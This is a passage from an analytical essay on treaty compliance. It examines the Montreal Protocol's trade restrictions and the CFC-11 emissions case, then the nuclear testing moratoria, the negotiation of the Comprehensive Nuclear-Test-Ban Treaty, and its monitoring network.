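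The dates fit too. South Korea acceded on 27 February 1992, and its membership took effect on 27 May, the same day the list of restricted products containing CFCs came into force. The list did not include electronics, but in early 1992 a ban on goods made with CFCs was still possible.

This evidence is circumstantial. The matching dates could be a coincidence, and the OECD lists other reasons that applied to every country, including public concern about ozone and signals from multinational companies that CFCs would be phased out. A Korean manufacturer that expected its American customers to demand CFC-free goods might have switched without any treaty. Still, the trade clause, unlike the Fund, explains why a government with a growing CFC industry and little prospect of compensation would join.

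### Taiwan

Taiwan is not a member of the United Nations, and the protocol is open only to states and regional economic organisations, so it was unclear whether the trade bans applied to Taiwan. Article 4 refers to "any State not party". The United States and Japan held that Taiwan was not a "State not party" and that members could therefore go on trading with it. The European Commission disagreed. The European Community's regulation used the term "non-Parties", which could cover a territory that was not a state.

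Hong Kong traded CFCs with Taiwan and British companies had invested in plants there, so British officials wanted to keep trade open without letting Taiwan ignore the limits. According to a February 1993 letter from the Foreign and Commonwealth Office, British diplomats at the Copenhagen meeting had sounded out other delegations on two ways to apply the protocol to Taiwan without recognising it. Taiwan then raised the matter in a public statement, which ended any chance of winning China's agreement.

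The officials settled on less formal pressure. The Environment, Science and Energy Department's *Points to make*, a set of British speaking notes from the same period, proposed adopting the American reading while telling Taiwan privately that this depended on its "good behaviour". At the trade ministry, Fletcher argued that governments could lawfully restrict trade with Taiwan if its policy on CFCs fell short, although the protocol did not require them to. By June 1993, most of the relevant articles in a new draft European regulation used the words "any State not party", as Jill Barrett advised her Foreign Office colleagues in *Montreal Protocol* (1993).

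Taiwan phased out CFCs and halons before 2010. Its *HCFCs Consumption Management Regulations* (2017) require consumption of HCFCs, which first replaced CFCs in many uses, to be zero from 2030, the deadline for rich members of the protocol. Developing members have longer. The regulations also allow trade in HCFCs only with states or regions that comply with the protocol. Taiwan thus follows the stricter timetable and applies a version of the trade clause to others, although it has no vote and the Fund pays only for members.

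Taiwan followed the ozone rules although no side payment was available to it, which is good evidence that such payments were not always necessary. Its conduct is weaker evidence that the trade clause was effective. The British papers show that a threat existed, but they do not record how much it mattered to Taiwan's government compared with its wish for international standing or the availability of substitutes.

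### How other outsiders qualified for an exemption

The protocol let its members exempt outside states from the trade bans if those states met its limits and could document it. In November 1992 the members granted this exemption to Colombia, which had submitted its data and was preparing to join. Any other outside state that declared itself in full compliance by 31 March 1993 and sent supporting data could go on importing the chemicals until the members made a final decision at their next meeting.

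The members asked the Implementation Committee, a standing body of ten governments that handles compliance, to review the data. According to Victor, the committee considered data from 22 non-party states and accepted the data from 13 as sufficient. The members as a whole then made the final decision.

Up to the end of 1995 the committee concentrated on whether countries had sent their data. Although it had the power to verify the figures, it did not try to, so an outsider that misreported its consumption ran little risk of exposure. To get the exemption, outsiders still had to count their CFCs and report the results, which many members had failed to do.

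### What the ratification record can prove

The dates in the Ozone Secretariat's handbook also suggest that the trade restrictions prompted some states to join. Thirty-seven states joined in the ten months from October 1992 to July 1993, compared with 33 in the previous 33 months. A few in each group were successors to states that had broken up. The ban on exports to outsiders began in the middle of those ten months, and the ban on products containing CFCs was due by the end of May 1993. Dominica, Grenada, Jamaica, Lebanon and Peru all joined on 31 March 1993, the last day for outsiders to claim the exemption.

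One would expect this pattern if trade restrictions were driving countries to join. But the permanent Multilateral Fund also began work in January 1993, so a developing country that joined that spring both escaped the bans and became eligible for money. The dates alone cannot show how much each motive mattered. Researchers have tried to find out more in three statistical studies.

*The Voluntary Provision of a Pure Public Good* (Murdoch and Sandler, 1997) examined changes in CFC emissions in about sixty countries in the late 1980s, before the protocol required any reduction. It compared these changes with a model in which each government, taking other countries' cuts as given, cuts emissions only until a further cut would cost its own country more than it gained. Richer and politically freer countries tended to cut more, as the model predicts. The paper concluded that the protocol may have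 largely confirmed what governments were already willing to do.

Their result supports the view that the treaty was shallow for its early members. It provides little evidence about the trade clause, because the first import ban took effect only in 1990 and the countries that most needed persuading, such as China and India, joined later. The treaty may have contributed even to the early cuts, since companies and governments knew from 1987 that limits were coming.

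In *Why Cooperate?* (2003), Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg asked whether one country's decision to ratify affected another's. They used a probit model, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, and allowed for links between trading partners' decisions. They found little sign of such influence. This is evidence against Barrett's tipping threshold, under which each new member should make its trading partners keener to join. But a yes-or-no measure discards the order in which countries joined, and trade between two countries is only a rough guide to what either would lose from a ban on CFCs, since they might trade mostly in unaffected goods such as wheat.

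Wagner (2016), in *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, used ratification dates and modeled joining a treaty as a game played over time. In each period, every country outside the treaty compares the value of joining now with the value of waiting, and the value of membership rises over the years. Governments join sooner and in clusters if other countries' accession makes membership more attractive, but delay if it makes free riding more attractive. Wagner found that ratifications of the Montreal Protocol made joining more attractive to other countries.

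Of the three results, Wagner's best fits the view that the trade clause led governments to join, and he used more of the information in the record than a yes-or-no model can. His result still does not separate the clause's effect from other influences. Governments may also have joined because their neighbours did, or because each new member made staying out more embarrassing. Wagner ran simulations to explore different explanations, but these depend on the assumptions in his game model. Studies of ratification also miss any outsider that changes its conduct without joining, as Taiwan did.

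### How members have used the clause since

By 2009 every state had joined the original protocol, but many had not yet accepted all the amendments. South Korea, which had perhaps joined because of the trade clause, broke that clause by exporting HCFCs to a state outside the Copenhagen Amendment. UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXII/16* (2010) records exports of 37 tonnes in 2008 and 18.2 tonnes in 2009, for which the protocol's members found South Korea in non-compliance. South Korea had reported the exports itself and undertook to authorise no more, so the members took no action beyond monitoring.

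The amounts were tiny, and South Korea lost only the sales when the members responded. Still, the case suggests that members were applying the clause two decades after it began, and that a member would give up a small trade rather than defend that trade. It is not evidence of how members would treat a large and valuable trade with an important outsider.

The Kigali Amendment of 2016, which phases down HFCs, has a similar trade rule that takes effect much more slowly. It bans imports and exports of HFCs between members and outsiders from 1 January 2033, provided that at least 70 parties have ratified by then. The amendment entered into force in 2019, so outsiders had fourteen years before they would lose any trade, compared with one year under the original protocol.

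More than 160 parties had ratified by 2025, long before the ban was due to take effect. A distant ban may still influence a company deciding where to build a factory that will run for thirty years. But most of these governments had other reasons to join, including access to the Fund and the example of the large economies, so their early ratification is weak evidence that the trade rule influenced them.

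### The CFC-11 emissions from eastern China

Trade restrictions and side payments can bring a country into a treaty without ensuring that companies there obey it, as the members discovered in 2018. CFC-11 was once commonly used to blow insulating foam, and the protocol had ended its production worldwide by 2010, apart from small exempted uses. Old foam and equipment still leaked it, so scientists expected emissions to fall slowly as these wore out.

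Instead, annual CFC-11 emissions rose by an estimated 13,000 tonnes, or about 25 percent, according to Montzka and colleagues (2018) in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*. They reported that the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012, and thought that new, unreported production was the likely cause. The evidence suggested that the increase came from eastern Asia but did not identify a particular country.

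*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby et al., 2019) identified eastern China as the main source. The study used measurements from stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma. CFC-11 levels spiked when the wind came from certain directions, and computer models of the weather traced the path that air had taken. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, and the increase came mostly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces. It accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the global increase.

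Investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, had meanwhile posed as buyers and approached Chinese foam companies. In 2018 the group reported that 18 companies in ten provinces had confirmed using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. The Chinese government stepped up inspections and closed illegal plants. By 2019 CFC-11 emissions from eastern China had fallen to roughly their earlier level, and global emissions had also dropped sharply.

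The members expressed serious concern but never formally found China in non-compliance. South Korea had received such a finding for two shipments totalling 55 tonnes of a much less damaging chemical. The outcomes differed because the system relies on governments' own reports, and so works best against governments that are willing to report. South Korea's government had authorised and reported its exports, whereas China's reported figures showed no sign of the illegal production, and Chinese officials maintained that they had not known of it.

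The detection was partly luck, because the two stations happened to lie downwind of the factories. The rest of the increase had no known source. Stations that can trace emissions cover parts of eastern Asia, Europe, North America and Australia, but little of Africa, South America or India. Illegal production in those regions could show up in the global total without anyone being able to locate it.

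The gaps were still under discussion in 2025. In a briefing for an informal meeting on the protocol, EIA (2025) noted that the members' reviews after the CFC-11 case had identified a range of weaknesses in the protocol's institutions, and questioned whether its controls were adequate for the remaining phase-outs and for HFCs. By then, new measurements had drawn attention to China again over rising emissions of methyl bromide and of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas formed as a by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22.

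## 1991–1998: Testing moratoria and a test-ban treaty that never entered into force

All five states that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises as nuclear powers had stopped testing before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996. They stopped one at a time, mostly by declaring moratoria. The test-ban treaty has no equivalent of the Montreal Protocol's trade clause or fund. If it influenced the five states' decisions to stop, it did so while governments were still negotiating it.

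### What the tests were for

Governments tested nuclear weapons to develop new warheads and to check that existing designs were reliable and safe. By 1992, the main argument for testing was safety. In a Senate debate that August (*Energy and Water Development Appropriations Act*, Congressional Record, 1992), Senator Bennett Johnston argued that most American warheads lacked modern protections, such as explosives that are almost impossible to detonate by accident. He submitted a list of 32 accidents involving American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980, none of which had caused a nuclear explosion.

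Countries have conducted more than 2,000 nuclear tests, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), almost all of them before the 1990s. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* puts the American total at 1,054. France conducted 210, according to *Les grands enjeux pour la France de l'arrêt des essais nucléaires* (2026) by the CEA, the French atomic energy agency. A 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but its members could still test underground.

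### Russia, France and the United States stop

The Soviet Union had tried a moratorium in the 1980s, but the United States did not join it. Bidgood and Revill (2026) recount in *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* that Mikhail Gorbachev halted Soviet tests in August 1985 and invited Ronald Reagan to do the same. Over the next 19 months the United States held more than 20 tests, and Gorbachev gave up the moratorium after an American test in February 1987. Reagan's officials remembered that an earlier Soviet leader had begun a moratorium in 1958 and abruptly resumed testing three years later. They were also modernising the American arsenal, while Soviet modernisation had slowed. Reagan complained that the Soviets had "finished their tests" and wanted to stop the United States from catching up.

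Gorbachev announced another one-year halt on 5 October 1991, in reply to President George H. W. Bush's unilateral cuts in nuclear weapons. This time other governments followed. The Soviet offer had hardly changed, but the Cold War had ended and the United States and the Soviet Union had just signed a treaty to reduce their long-range weapons. Rivals seem to copy a unilateral halt only when they have little need to test.

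France followed on 8 April 1992, when Prime Minister Pierre Bérégovoy told parliament that the country would suspend its Pacific tests for the rest of the year. He linked the decision to progress on disarmament and non-proliferation. The same day, according to CEA, President François Mitterrand wrote to the leaders of the other four nuclear powers to propose that they stop too.

In Washington, supporters of a testing halt cited these examples against Bush, who wanted to continue testing. "Russia has stopped nuclear testing, and so has France," a House member complained that May (Congressional Record, 1992). In June the House voted 237 to 167 for a one-year halt that would lapse if any former Soviet republic tested, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Nuclear Weapons Testing Moratorium*. In August the Senate passed a longer-term plan by 68 to 26, enough to override a veto.

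The Senate plan banned tests until July 1993, then allowed up to 15, mainly to check new safety features, and ended American testing after September 1996. Bush signed it on 2 October 1992. According to a senior Republican quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Passes Nuclear Weapons Test Ban; Bush Likely to Sign Bill*, this was partly because Democrats had attached it to a bill that also funded a huge physics project in Texas, a state he needed for re-election. In *Statement on Signing the Energy and Water Development Appropriations Act, 1993*, Bush (1992) objected that the law made American testing "dependent on actions by another country".

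His complaint is good evidence of reciprocity because he disliked the condition and had no reason to exaggerate it. But the Soviet and French halts gave Congress an argument for the measure without persuading Bush. The Texas project helped win his reluctant approval.

The American law then strengthened the case for restraint in Moscow. In February 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, had ordered preparations for two to four tests in case the moratorium ended, and his defence minister, Pavel Grachev, wanted to resume testing in mid-1993. The Moscow Times' *Grachev Backs Nuclear Tests* quoted a Russian lawmaker as saying that what happened next "depends on the U. S. and France". In October 1992 Yeltsin extended the moratorium to mid-1993 to reciprocate American and French cuts in testing, according to The Independent's *Yeltsin extends nuclear test ban*.

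*Statement from Ernest J. Moniz* (2022) credits the American law with prompting other countries to stop testing. This gives the law too much credit, since Russia and France had stopped first. The law more plausibly kept them from starting again.

### Britain loses its test site

Britain tested its warheads at the American site in Nevada, so the American law halted British tests as well. The British government rejected a moratorium of its own in October 1992, according to a headline in JPRS (1992), an American digest of foreign news. The following summer it still hoped that the new American president, Bill Clinton, would allow testing again.

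Britain's government wanted to test but could not, because the United States controlled the only site it used. Britain's halt therefore shows little about the effect of reciprocity or stigma. It resembles the effect of the Montreal Protocol's ban on selling CFCs to countries outside the treaty, although Congress was not trying to punish Britain and had allowed for a few British tests before 1996.

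### How far each halt depended on the others

In July 1993 Clinton extended the American moratorium to at least September 1994, so the United States never used the 15 tests that Congress had allowed. He conceded that more tests would make the weapons somewhat safer and more reliable, but he thought they would lead other countries to resume testing and would damage American efforts against proliferation. He said he would have the Energy Department prepare to test if another nation broke the moratorium.

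Yeltsin similarly promised that Russia would not test until another state "observing" the moratorium resumed testing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Clinton Adds 15 Months to Ban on Nuclear Tests*. China had never declared a moratorium, so a Chinese test would not have released Russia from its promise, but a French test would have.

France resumed testing in September 1995 under a new president, Jacques Chirac. The Moscow Times' *An End to Nuclear Tests* had warned that French and Chinese testing might prompt other states to test in turn, but neither Russia nor the United States did. Reciprocity, at least in the strict form Yeltsin had stated, does not explain their restraint. France had announced a short final series, which gave its rivals less to fear than an open-ended programme would have.

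The treaty negotiations, which began in Geneva in January 1994, were another reason for restraint. In 1996 the Clinton administration opposed a Senate amendment on testing because it risked "delaying or derailing" the talks, according to a letter in the Congressional Record. The prospect of a treaty was therefore affecting US policy before the treaty existed, although the United States never ratified it.

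### The bargain of 1995

Under the 1968 NPT, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and the five nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament. The treaty's initial 25-year term ended in 1995, and that May its members extended it indefinitely. They also all agreed to work to complete a test ban no later than 1996. Clinton (1995) acknowledged this commitment in *Statement on Comprehensive Nuclear Weapons Test Ban Negotiations*.

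The non-nuclear states thus agreed to make the NPT permanent partly in exchange for a promised test ban. They then had little power to enforce that promise because they could no longer threaten to let the treaty expire. China tested within 48 hours of the conference's end, and France soon announced that it would resume testing.

The bargain nevertheless set a deadline, which France and China met. Both argued that they needed some final tests to gather enough data to stop for good, according to *30 years later* (2026), an article by IPPNW, an international doctors' group that campaigns against nuclear weapons. France ended its series in January 1996, after six explosions. China had long said it would stop when everyone else did, and it held its last test that July.

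### What the treaty prohibits

Article I forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". The nuclear powers had all initially sought exceptions. France and Britain wanted to hold safety tests in exceptional circumstances, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group. The United States wanted to allow explosions equivalent to about four pounds of TNT, and in 1995 the Pentagon asked for a limit of 500 tonnes. China wanted to keep the right to use nuclear explosions for mining and other civilian purposes.

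Clinton rejected the Pentagon's request in August 1995 and endorsed a "zero yield" treaty, which would ban nuclear explosions of every size. France took the same position that week. The treaty's text sets no minimum size, and the five powers understand it to forbid any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction. China gave up its civilian exception in return for a clause that lets a future conference consider allowing one. Members would have to agree to the exception by consensus twice, so the clause gave China little more than a way to back down.

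A complete ban is simpler than one with a threshold, but very small explosions are hard to detect. Clinton admitted that American monitoring could not reliably detect them. The treaty provides for a worldwide monitoring network and on-site inspections, but the inspections cannot begin until the treaty enters into force.

### Why 44 states had to ratify

Russia, Britain, China, Pakistan and Egypt wanted the treaty to take effect only once every state able to test had joined. Negotiators took those states to be the five nuclear powers plus India, Israel and Pakistan. India and Israel objected to being singled out, so several delegations proposed longer lists that included them, rather than naming only the eight. The Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997), an account of the negotiations, describes the main alternatives.

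| Condition for entry into force | Supporters | Could India block it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed number of states, such as 65 | India, Australia and many others | No |
| 40 states plus the five nuclear powers | United States | No |
| Any 65 of the 68 states with nuclear reactors | Iran | No |
| A list of about 75 states, with a conference after two years that could waive it | Australia | Only until the conference |
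| All 68 states with nuclear reactors | Russia, China | Yes |
| 44 named states, with no waiver | The chairman's final text | Yes |

The chairman, Jaap Ramaker of the Netherlands, had tried to let the treaty enter into force without every required state. Under a June 1996 proposal, 75 ratifications might have been enough if the required states had not all ratified within five years. Russia and Britain rejected it. With time running out, Ramaker gave in and required ratification by 44 listed states, those that had nuclear reactors and had taken part in the 1996 negotiations as members of the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. If any of them holds out, the others can meet to discuss how to speed up ratification, but they cannot waive the requirement.

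The Montreal Protocol had a two-thirds threshold for taking effect, so even the United States, with about 31 percent of world consumption, could not have stopped it alone. Each additional member brought the protocol closer to taking effect, whatever any one holdout did. The test-ban treaty, by contrast, needs all 44 required ratifications, and 43 have the same legal effect as none. A government that wants to stay free to test can also sign the treaty, get credit for signing, and rely on another government's refusal to keep it from taking effect. Nine of the 44 ratifications were still missing in September 2026.

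There was still a reasonable argument for the condition. A ban that bound the five nuclear powers but left India and Pakistan free to test would have let those two free ride, and Russia, China and Britain preferred no binding treaty to such a ban. They may also have been in no hurry to be bound themselves, although the Acronym Institute's account does not establish that.

### India's objection and the vote of 158 to 3

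India had two main complaints. It wanted the treaty to commit the nuclear powers to eliminating their weapons within a set period, but they refused. It also wanted the treaty to ban experiments that release nuclear energy without an explosion, because otherwise the states with the most test data could continue to improve their weapons in the laboratory while everyone else had to stop.

The 44-state condition gave India a third reason to object. Arundhati Ghose, India's ambassador, said that her country would not accept language affecting its "sovereign right" to decide whether to join. Ramaker replied that the condition placed no duty on India. He was legally correct, but the condition did make India answerable for whether the treaty took effect for other states. India had already withdrawn its offer to host monitoring stations.

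The Conference on Disarmament works by consensus, which allowed India to block the text's adoption. Australia then took the treaty to the United Nations General Assembly, which approved it on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3. India, Bhutan and Libya voted against, and five states abstained, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Signature on Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Of the 44, only India, Pakistan and North Korea had not signed by March 1997.

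The vote bypassed India's veto over the treaty's text, but India could still block its entry into force. The vote also recorded how large the majority was, which mattered when India tested nuclear weapons two years later.

### The substitute offered to the weapons laboratories

American weapons designers had warned for years that warheads would become unreliable without tests. Clinton responded with "stockpile stewardship", a programme to maintain them without nuclear testing. Scientists run computer simulations based on data from past tests and check parts of the simulations with subcritical experiments, in which conventional explosives compress nuclear material without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction.

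The directors of the weapons laboratories assured Clinton that the programme could work. In return, he promised to seek steady funding for at least a decade, to maintain the laboratories and to keep the country able to resume testing. Officials would have to certify the stockpile every year. If they lost confidence in an essential type of warhead, Clinton would be prepared to withdraw from the treaty and test.

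Foreign Policy In Focus, an American think tank critical of the programme, accused the administration of having "bought" the laboratories' support. The arrangement looks like a side payment, except that the money went to a government's own experts rather than a foreign state. France began a similar programme, called Simulation, when it stopped testing in 1996. A White House briefing (1995) indicated that the United States would share some of its methods with the French.

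Congress imposed the American testing moratorium in 1992, while President George H. W. Bush still insisted that tests were necessary. Clinton did not order the stockpile stewardship programme until about a year later, so the programme cannot explain why the halt began. But it did make a permanent ban acceptable to people who could probably have defeated one.

Simulation also differed from the substitutes for CFCs, which became cheaper and could in principle be adopted by any company. Simulation works best for states that have already tested a great deal, so a state that expects a ban has a reason to test first, as France and China both did.

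### India and Pakistan test, May 1998

India had tested once, in 1974, and called the explosion peaceful. On 11 May 1998 it set off three devices at Pokhran, and two days later it set off two more. According to the Embassy of India's *India conducts nuclear tests* (1998), the later two were meant to provide data for computer simulation and subcritical experiments. India had accused the nuclear powers of keeping these substitutes for explosive testing to themselves, and it was now acquiring them.

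Indian leaders also gave broader reasons for the tests. In Parliament, the government argued that restraint "has to arise from strength" and that the tests had removed doubts about India's capability. Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee blamed a "flawed non-proliferation regime". India may have hurried because of the treaty, though this is an inference from the timing. From 1999, the treaty's supporters could hold conferences on speeding up ratification, which were bound to put pressure on India.

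In a clear case of reciprocity, Pakistan responded to India's tests within three weeks by conducting its own on 28 and 30 May. Its representative at the United Nations said that India's actions had left Pakistan "no choice" and that it wanted to restore the strategic balance.

American law required the president to impose sanctions, including cuts in aid, arms sales and government credit, on any state that tested a nuclear device, other than the five nuclear powers. The White House announced the sanctions against India on 13 May, and Japan took measures of its own. The sanctions deterred neither India, which could foresee them because they were automatic, nor Pakistan, which tested after seeing them imposed on India.

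On 14 May the Security Council called India's tests contrary to the "de facto moratorium", according to the United Nations' *Security Council Deplores Nuclear Tests Conducted by India* (1998). India had not joined any moratorium or signed the treaty, so the Council was holding India to a standard it had never accepted. On 6 June the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1172, which condemned the tests by India and Pakistan, demanded that they conduct no more, and urged them to join the test-ban treaty and the NPT.

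The resolution imposed no sanctions, and Russia's representative, Sergey Lavrov, said the sanctions that individual countries had adopted were unjustified. The United Nations' *Resolution 1172 (1998) Unanimously Adopted* (1998) records Costa Rica's representative acknowledging that the Council had not protested against nuclear tests in the past. The stigma was new, and it came partly from states that had tested hundreds of times. Pakistan replied that nobody could enforce a treaty's provisions on non-parties.

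### Penalties or a finished programme

India announced on 13 May that its planned series of tests was complete, and by the end of the month it had declared a voluntary moratorium. When the Security Council demanded a halt to testing, Vajpayee called the demand "redundant", in a statement reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *6 June Security Council Resolution, 8 June Indian Response* (1998). Pakistan declared its own moratorium on 11 June.

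These dates make it more likely that both governments stopped because they had finished. India ended its series on the day Washington announced sanctions, too soon for them to have done much damage. India's announcement is not conclusive, because a government under pressure would also say that it had planned to stop. But France and China had behaved in much the same way two years earlier without facing American sanctions, and India's government reported that the results matched its scientists' expectations.

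The penalties probably had more influence on what the two governments promised next. India offered in May to consider accepting some of the treaty's obligations, and in September both prime ministers pledged to sign it. Both governments had a reason to make such offers because they wanted relief from sanctions. Neither country had signed by June 1999, according to the Acronym Institute, so the pressure had not produced a legal commitment.

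The tests also lifted a US legal ban on testing, which applied after September 1996 only as long as no other country tested. The Clinton administration kept to the moratorium anyway, as the Heritage Foundation's *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty and U.S. Nuclear Disarmament* pointed out in criticising the treaty. Pakistan had responded to India's tests with its own within weeks, but none of the five nuclear powers resumed testing.

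## 1999–2026: Why nuclear testing stayed rare without a binding treaty

On 13 October 1999 the United States Senate rejected the test-ban treaty, which needed 67 votes and got 48. Only four Republicans supported it, according to USIS Washington File's *Congressional Report, Wednesday, October 13* (1999). Opponents doubted that the country could keep its warheads safe and reliable without tests, or detect cheating by Russia and China. But International Information Programs' *Congressional Report* (1999) described a consensus among Senate Republicans that the American moratorium on testing should continue, and Clinton promised that it would.

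It did continue, and most other countries also refrained from testing. Robert Floyd heads the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), the Vienna body preparing for the treaty to enter into force. In *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd* (Floyd, 2026), he counted more than 2,000 nuclear explosions in the fifty years after 1945, but fewer than a dozen announced tests in the thirty years after the treaty opened for signature. Since 1998, only North Korea has announced a nuclear test.

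### What a signatory still owes

Some American opponents wanted the Senate to vote so that the country would no longer have a signatory's duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose. Leading senators of both parties had tried to postpone the vote, probably until 2001. According to an argument printed in the Congressional Record, a delay would leave the United States bound by a treaty it was never going to ratify.

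The Senate's vote against the treaty didn't settle whether the United States still had a legal duty as a signatory. Clinton said he would keep fighting for the treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium*, and no later president has withdrawn the American signature. SWP's *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), a paper from a German foreign-policy institute, treats the duty as still applying to the United States, China and Russia.

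A government can end this duty by announcing that it will not ratify the treaty, so the duty probably isn't what has kept governments from testing for decades. It does give them a standard to hold each other to, and the United States used it against China in 2026.

### How the monitoring network works

The treaty provides for an International Monitoring System to detect nuclear explosions anywhere in the world. When complete, the system will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. The table shows the planned numbers, from CTBTO's *The International Monitoring System*, and the numbers certified as meeting the technical standards, from CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

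| Type of station | What it picks up | Planned | Certified by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic | Shock waves travelling through the ground | 170 | 155 |
| Hydroacoustic | Sound waves travelling through the ocean | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound | Sound in the air, too low for people to hear | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles and gases in the air | 80 | 73 |

An underground explosion sends shock waves through the surrounding rock, and analysts work out where it happened from when the waves reach different seismic stations. They also compare compressional waves, which push and pull the rock along their path, with shear waves, which move it from side to side. Explosions tend to produce strong compressional waves and weak shear waves, but some earthquakes look similar.

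Each station adds a digital signature to its data so that nobody can alter them unnoticed, and its equipment sits in enclosures with tamper detectors. The data travel to Vienna almost immediately by satellite, mobile network or internet. Software there groups signals from different stations into probable events, which analysts review. The CTBTO sends the raw data and the analysts' bulletins to every signatory, but it leaves governments to decide whether anyone has broken the ban.

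Shock waves alone cannot show that an explosion was nuclear, because a large enough chemical explosion produces them too. The proof comes from radioactive material, usually xenon, a gas that can escape from an underground test. It may take days or weeks to drift to a radionuclide station, and analysts then use weather models to trace it back towards its source. The air always contains some radioactive xenon from other sources, in widely varying amounts, so the CTBTO has run mobile detectors in Japan to measure normal levels.

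Since the treaty is not in force, the organisation it describes does not yet legally exist. The signatories set up a Preparatory Commission in November 1996 to build the network, and the commission has run it provisionally since. Lassina Zerbo, a former head of the commission, said it was operating the network "as if we were into force", according to EARTH Magazine's *Beyond the bomb*. Local institutions run the stations under contract. Fifty of the 89 host countries have signed agreements with the commission that, among other things, exempt its equipment from customs duties.

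Several of the states keeping the treaty from entering into force help run its monitoring network. The United States, China and Russia all host stations and contribute money. China gained a newly certified infrasound station in 2025, and that spring the CTBTO trained Russian station operators near Moscow, less than two years after Russia withdrew its ratification. A country that takes part makes its own tests easier to detect but gets data on other countries' tests. Holdouts have accepted this form of restraint, perhaps because each expects to learn more than it reveals.

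A lack of money may threaten the network more than politics does. Many stations have equipment near or past the end of its planned life, and the signatories did not increase the CTBTO's budget for 2026 and 2027, even for inflation. As of August 2026, the United States had not paid its contribution for the year, according to SWP.

### What the network recorded, and what it cannot settle

The network detected all six North Korean tests, although it was only partly built when they began. CTBTO says that 22 stations recorded the first test in October 2006, 61 recorded the second in May 2009, and 96 recorded the third in February 2013. Governments received data on the 2013 test before North Korea announced it. Two more tests followed in January and September 2016. More than 100 stations recorded the last and largest test, on 3 September 2017, and CTBTO put its magnitude at 6.1.

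The evidence from radioactivity was less consistent. A station at Yellowknife in northern Canada detected radioactive xenon two weeks after the first test, and stations in Japan and Russia detected it after the third, but nobody found any after the second. The evidence that the second test was nuclear was still convincing, because the shock waves came from a known test site and North Korea said the explosion was nuclear. The shock waves would have been less convincing if North Korea had denied it.

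The CTBTO says the network can identify any explosion equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3 percent of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. This is better than the 1,000-tonne target SWP gives for the seismic stations. The network often registers much smaller events, but its data don't always show what caused them.

The detection limit varies by location. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, cites research suggesting that analysts can recognise far smaller explosions at old test sites, where they have recordings of past tests for comparison. Some governments also have seismic networks more sensitive than the CTBTO's. But a state can muffle an underground explosion to make it look smaller.

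An explosion too small to identify can still be useful. According to Liang, a 2012 report by the US National Academies of Sciences found that tests below 100 tonnes could help a country check the safety of its warheads and develop some low-yield weapons. Somewhat larger tests could help it improve its designs. The network makes it very hard to hide a test of a full-sized weapon, but smaller tests, which the treaty also forbids, can go unidentified.

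The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty lets members demand an explanation of a suspicious event and send inspectors to the site to look for physical evidence, but only once the treaty enters into force. The CTBTO continues to train inspectors anyway and planned a large field exercise in Namibia for 2026, the first since 2014.

### Why most nuclear states have held back

The simplest explanation for US restraint is that the country has had no technical need to test. Physics World's *US rejects nuclear test ban treaty* (1999) reports that, before the Senate vote, the directors of the three US weapons laboratories and 32 Nobel laureates in physics argued that the United States could maintain its warheads without testing. Since its moratorium began in 1992, it has carried out 34 subcritical experiments, part of a wider programme of simulation and research that costs $10 billion to $16 billion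 a year. SWP concludes that no current problem with a complete weapon urgently requires an underground test.

The freeze also protects an American advantage. The United States conducted 1,054 tests and the Soviet Union 715, while China conducted only 45, with poorer instruments. If testing resumed, China could fill large gaps in the data it needs for simulation, while the United States would learn comparatively little. The United States also leads Russia in simulation. SWP therefore argues that the United States has the most to lose if every country resumes testing. Experts interviewed by Losey (2025) in *Experts* also warned that renewed testing would help other countries catch up.

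This is a serious objection to treating the moratorium as a triumph of cooperation. By the standard of Downs and colleagues, American restraint is shallow because the United States gives up very little by not testing. Its restraint may even be a way of keeping rivals behind, and India made much the same complaint during the treaty negotiations.

But the argument explains restraint much better in countries that have tested a lot than in those that have tested far less. China has roughly doubled its arsenal in recent years, to about 600 warheads, with no acknowledged test since 1996. India and Pakistan stopped in 1998 after a handful of explosions each. All three could probably learn a good deal from more tests. Unless they have tested in secret, something has kept them from testing, and their restraint is better evidence that outside influences matter than anything the United States has done.

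One possible reason countries have refrained from nuclear testing is fear that others would follow. This applies to India and Pakistan, since each would expect the other to respond. It is a less convincing explanation for China's restraint in its rivalry with the United States, because China would gain more than the United States from a general return to testing. China may worry more about India, which has tested even less than China and would have more to learn.

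The record since 1998 does not support strict reciprocity. India's tests that year removed the legal bar on American testing, and North Korea has since tested six times, but none of the five recognised nuclear powers has openly resumed testing in response. Tests by weaker states do not seem to be enough to make them resume. Nobody knows whether a test by one of the five would be enough, because none of them has announced one since 1996.

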